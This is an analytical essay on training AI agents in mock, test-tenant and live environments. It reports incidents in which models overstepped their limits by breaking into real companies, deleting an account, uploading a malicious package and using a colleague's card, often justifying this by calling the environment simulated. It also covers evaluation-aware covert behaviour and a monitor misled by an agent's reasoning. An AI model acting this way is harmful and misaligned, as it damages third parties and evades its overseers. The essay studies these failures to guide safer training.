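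Severe cases also seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious, although more than a tenth of its production environments had been faulty in April.

Researchers could test the rule directly by training two copies of a model on the same blocked tasks and rewarding only one copy for honest reports. They could then give both copies new blocked tasks, plant a credential within reach and compare how often each copy uses it.

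## Weighing realism against damage

An experiment with blocked tasks and a planted key could use a mock shop, a test account or a real shop, and the results might differ. Training involves the same choice. Mistakes in a mock shop do almost no damage, but an agent that has only practised there may be unprepared for a real shop.

### Whether skills carry over

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) uses a framework from robotics and control research to compare simulated and real environments on four points: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes in response, and what earns a reward. A mock shop can differ from a real one on all four. Its error messages may be clearer, it may accept a call that the real shop forbids, it may instantly complete a refund that a bank would take days to settle, and its checker may give full marks for work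 that would annoy a customer. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that agents trained on simplified imitations can learn strategies that fail on real services.

Two experiments trained small models on imitations of real services and then tested them on live ones. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write 85 synthetic tool services based on real documentation. They trained models on example solutions, then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real tool servers. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent build working copies of websites from screenshots. They had a model attempt tasks on 97 of the copies and fine-tuned it on the attempts that passed an automatic check, a simpler method than reinforcement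 learning. They then tested it on 220 tasks on live websites that it had not trained on.

| Study | Model | Live tasks passed before | Live tasks passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.03% | 3.09% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4.12% | 9.97% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5.15% | 13.75% |
| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 13.18% | 20.45% |
| Chae and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 11.36% | 24.55% |

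So some skill does transfer, although the trained models still failed most of the tasks. Training on imitations can also make a model worse at other tasks. On a separate test of telecom customer support, the score of the largest of Xu and colleagues' models fell from 21.93% to 13.16%. Neither study trained a matching model on the live services, so we can't tell from these figures how much the models missed by training on imitations.

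They also give little information about logins. Chae and colleagues excluded test tasks on sites that block web agents. Most of their copied sites had a working login page, but the interface they used to generate and check tasks omits payments and authentication.

Other studies train agents in one imitation environment and test them in another. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) found that models trained only on interfaces simulated by a language model did better on WebArena, but WebArena consists of self-hosted websites rather than the live web.

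A simulated service can reproduce some of the difficulty of a real one. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains agents on 20 tool servers that run actual code and keep separate data for each rollout. An agent can run into an empty balance or an expired coupon, which stored replies would miss.

People are harder to copy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. An agent trained only with simulated customers may be poorly prepared for angry real ones.

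Some habits that transfer from training can be both useful and risky. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) found that training on synthetic websites also improved work in desktop programs, partly because the trained model gave up less easily. Asked to switch a code editor to Arabic, the original model stopped after 5 steps, while the trained one kept trying for 15 and succeeded. The same persistence could lead an agent that gets a 403 error to look for someone else's key.

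### Whether care carries over

An agent that can tell a mock service from a real one may behave differently in each. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being evaluated and more often when they are not, so part of the improvement may disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it.

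Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. They come from the simulated test described earlier, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. In about three-quarters of the runs where Claude Mythos 5 did severe harm, Anthropic found that it had treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less often, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

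These findings are compatible. Treating a task as a test can give a model a reason to behave well, because someone is judging its conduct, but it can also make harmful actions easier to justify, because there is nobody to hurt. In both cases, behaviour in the test is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

The second kind of reasoning also appears in training. Anthropic estimates that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or program was fake. That rate would give about 52 cases in 209,000 rollouts. The behaviour was concentrated in computer-use tasks, and in some of these a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords and bypassed logins. In one case it had no card for a ticket purchase, so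 it paid with a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

The model was right about these environments, and the behaviour became less common over the training run. But Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations. This is probably the best argument for realistic training, since a model with that tendency may treat a real customer's account as another exercise.

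### When the mistakes were real

The argument against realism is that when an agent uses a live service, a training error can harm real people or organisations. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

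In all six runs, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised the company's systems were real but assumed they belonged to the exercise. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

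In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to Python's public repository. It needed an email address to register, and most providers asked for a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. Early on, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real repository would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026.

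The exercise shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, tested whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the point of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

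In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had reasonable grounds to think that nothing was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence and identified two faults in the models. The first is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second is motivated reasoning (the assessment calls it biased reasoning), which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the work continue.

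The evidence for motivated reasoning comes mostly from replays of the transcripts. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in about 1% of its actions. In another test, just before the model committed to uploading the package, researchers greatly strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before.

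These tests cover a few transcripts, and language models graded many of the answers. Anthropic also says it did not find the root cause.

### Instructions instead of claims

The models were falsely told "You do not have internet access." A model that believes this and then reaches Python's package repository can infer that the repository must be a copy. It can then interpret further evidence that the site is real as a sign that the copy is very good. This helps explain Anthropic's advice to state boundaries as instructions. A model told not to access the internet has reason to stop when it reaches the repository, whether or not the repository is real.

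The replays of Opus 4.7 support the emphasis on permission. Anthropic measured how often the model went on to interact with the real company after different additions to the transcript:

| Addition | Replays with further contact |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

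Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. Telling it that it lacked permission did.

An instruction can become less effective as the model works. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns of its own work followed the reminder. A boundary stated in the opening prompt of a long rollout may therefore have little effect by the time the agent is about to cross it. The harness can repeat the boundary when the agent tries something out of scope, and should also refuse the call.

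### Two measured rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access open during cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models in July 2026, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

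Scaled to 100,000 rollouts, the two rates are:

Anthropic: 6 / 141,006 × 100,000 ≈ 4

AISI: 10 / 122 × 100,000 ≈ 8,200

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's. Small numbers don't explain the difference. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 2 to 9 for Anthropic and 4,500 to 14,400 for AISI. AISI's runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages on GitHub that later agents found and used, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

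The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted runs that broke into a real organisation, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic divided by every run that could have reached the internet, whether or not the model tried to, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts found seven runs that broke into a real organisation, or 0.0015 per 100,000, but many of those transcripts probably involved no route to the internet.

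The mix of models differed too. AISI attributes two of the 19 actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs. That is nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined. Errors in some of AISI's prompts also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents sometimes misbehaved with correct prompts as well.

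Neither rate applies to ordinary training tasks, because both come from exercises that instruct a model to break into computers. A refund task gives an agent far less reason to attack anyone, but the agent can still do harm in more ordinary ways, such as paying the wrong customer. It may do so in well over 8% of rollouts early in training, and the rate of such harm will change as training updates the model.

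The gap does show that the rate of harmful actions isn't a fixed property of agents that a designer can look up. It depends on the model, the task and the access, so developers have to measure it for their own tasks. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If n independent rollouts contain no harmful action, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

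After 10,000 rollouts with no harmful actions, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or about 63 harmful actions in a training run of 209,000 rollouts. Lowering that upper bound to one harmful action would take about 627,000 clean rollouts, three times as many as the training run itself. Testing on a mock therefore can't establish that live training would be safe, even if agents behaved identically in both. The developers also have to limit the damage a harmful action could do.

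### Four levels of access

| Level | Realism | Worst outcome | Reversibility | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock backend | Only what its developers copied | A spoiled rollout, if the sandbox has no way out | Complete | Building it and keeping it up to date |
| Test tenant | Real software with invented data | Stray emails, webhooks or bills | Good inside the tenant, poor for anything that leaves it | Accounts, resets and rate limits |
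| Read-only live access | Real data, but no practice at changing it | Private data in transcripts and trained models | No need to undo changes, but no way to undo a disclosure | Privacy review, filtering and rate limits |
| Scoped live write access | Nearly complete | Everything the scope permits, possibly in many rollouts | Depends on the action | Supervision, spending caps and compensation |

The order is approximate. Read-only access to a hospital's records could do more harm than permission to edit one public web page. Reading also has side effects on some services, such as marking a message as read or incurring a charge for each query, so a read-only scope needs the same testing as any other.

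Mocks have become cheap to start, but they still need work afterward. Chae and colleagues report that copying a website and generating its tasks cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes on average. Their method failed on 39 of 136 sites, and human reviewers found that the automatic check judged only 76% of sampled tasks correctly. The errors often occurred because a reset had changed the site's data. Still, a mock gives its developers full access to the database, which makes scoring much easier than on somebody else's service.

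Live access also requires a monitor, which can fail. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor for live training should therefore assess the actions without relying on the agent's explanation of them.

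### Choosing a level

The general rule is to use the least dangerous level that still trains the skill and to move up only for what that level can't teach. In practice:

1. Write down the skill and the features of the service that the agent needs in order to learn it, such as a particular error or delay.
2. Choose the least dangerous level that has those features.
3. Train there, and record every attempt to exceed the agent's permissions. Repair any task that provokes such attempts because it is impossible.
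4. Test the trained agent at the next level in a few hundred supervised runs, without updating the model.
5. If it does worse, read the failures. Where possible, copy the missing feature into the lower level and train there again.
6. Train at the higher level only if nobody can copy the feature and the developers could accept the worst outcome that the scope permits. Otherwise, leave the skill untrained or have a person approve each action.

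Separating training from testing does much of the work, because the number of rollouts, N, is one of the factors in expected damage. A test with 300 runs exposes the service to about one seven-hundredth as many attempts as a training run of 209,000. It is still large enough to detect a serious loss of skill. If the agent passes 70% of the test, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 2.6 percentage points,

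so a fall from 80% in the mock would stand out clearly.

Testing at a higher level also gives some protection against an agent that behaves well, or badly, only in a mock. That protection is limited because 300 clean runs are compatible with a harmful action in up to 1% of runs.

### Three tasks

An agent can learn nearly all of the refund task in a mock shop: finding the order, refunding the right amount, stopping after a 403, and checking whether a refund went through before trying again. The mock may lack the payment provider's own behaviour, which a test tenant supplies. Stripe's test mode, for example, has a card whose refunds appear to succeed and fail later. The agent should therefore train mostly on the mock, with a smaller share of its rollouts in test mode if the tests show a loss of skill.

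Live write access would add very little to training, because the agent learns from the text of the API's reply, which looks much the same whether or not $40 has actually been refunded. The first real refunds can wait until after training, with a person approving each one and a low daily limit.

With a mail server inside the environment, the agent can learn to choose the right recipients, attach the right file and avoid replying to everyone. Designers can add a commercial provider's permission rules and sending limits by using a tenant with that provider, as long as they block delivery to outside addresses.

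An agent can't fully learn how people respond at either level, because simulated users are too cooperative. Read-only access to a real mailbox would show it real conversations, but would also put private emails into the training data. It is safer to recruit volunteers who agree to receive and answer the agent's messages. The broker should block email to any other address, because a sent email can't be recalled. This setup gives the agent live write access with a very narrow scope. Volunteers can answer only a limited number of messages, so it suits testing and a small amount of training.

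In a task about deleting cloud servers, a mock can teach the agent to identify the server named in a request and to stop if the description fits two servers. It is less suited to teaching how deletion works in practice, where a server may take minutes to shut down or the provider may refuse to delete it because another resource depends on it. A test account with small, cheap servers behaves in these ways. Deleting one costs almost nothing, and the set-up program can create another.

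The hardest part of choosing which servers to delete is judging whether a server is still needed. Invented accounts tend to be tidy, while a real company may have a machine called "test-old-2" that runs its payroll. An agent with read-only access to a real inventory can learn this judgement by proposing deletions it cannot carry out. The checker compares each proposal with what the company's engineers decided. The designers should remove keys and customer data from the inventory before giving the agent access, since server settings often contain both.

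No step here requires permission to delete a live server, because the agent can make the same call in the test account. The PocketOS case showed that one deletion call can destroy a company's data in seconds. A backup would make the deletion reversible, but only if the backup is stored where the agent's credential can't reach it and someone has tested restoring it.

### Habits that fit only the mock

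Critics can argue that the early stages of this approach do lasting harm. By the time an agent reaches a real service, it has spent perhaps 200,000 rollouts in mock environments where its actions had no real consequences. It may have learned the mock's quirks and, worse, that it can use a colleague's card without permission. On this view, a few hundred later tests won't undo that training. Anthropic's suggestion that its models tend to think they are in a simulation is consistent with this concern.

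An agent's habits with credentials depend more on what the reward favors than on whether the service is real. A mock that gives full marks for a purchase with a colleague's card teaches the agent to use other people's cards. If the mock checks who owns each credential, the same purchase scores 0. Designers can enforce every rule of the real service in the mock, with no exceptions for an agent that justifies breaking one by saying it is only in a simulation. They can also vary the layout, wording and errors between rollouts so that the agent can't rely on one mock's quirks.

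Some evidence suggests that simulated training can teach restraint. Anthropic builds training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of tasks that teach such boundaries. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is most severe. The released Mythos 5, which trained without these tasks, scored about 4.1. Anthropic had left out early versions of the tasks, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now calls that a mistake.

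Realism also doesn't guarantee that an agent will be careful. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, because it assumed it had permission. An agent trained on live services with a careless scoring rule could learn to make the same assumption, and harm other people in the process.

The objection still partly holds, because Anthropic measured the improvement in simulated scenarios, and a model that had only learned to recognise that kind of test could score just as well. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its newer models' better results, because when those models said they were in a simulation, they were right. Its experiment would be more convincing if researchers repeated it in test tenants, where the software is real and the agent has less reason to think it is simulated.
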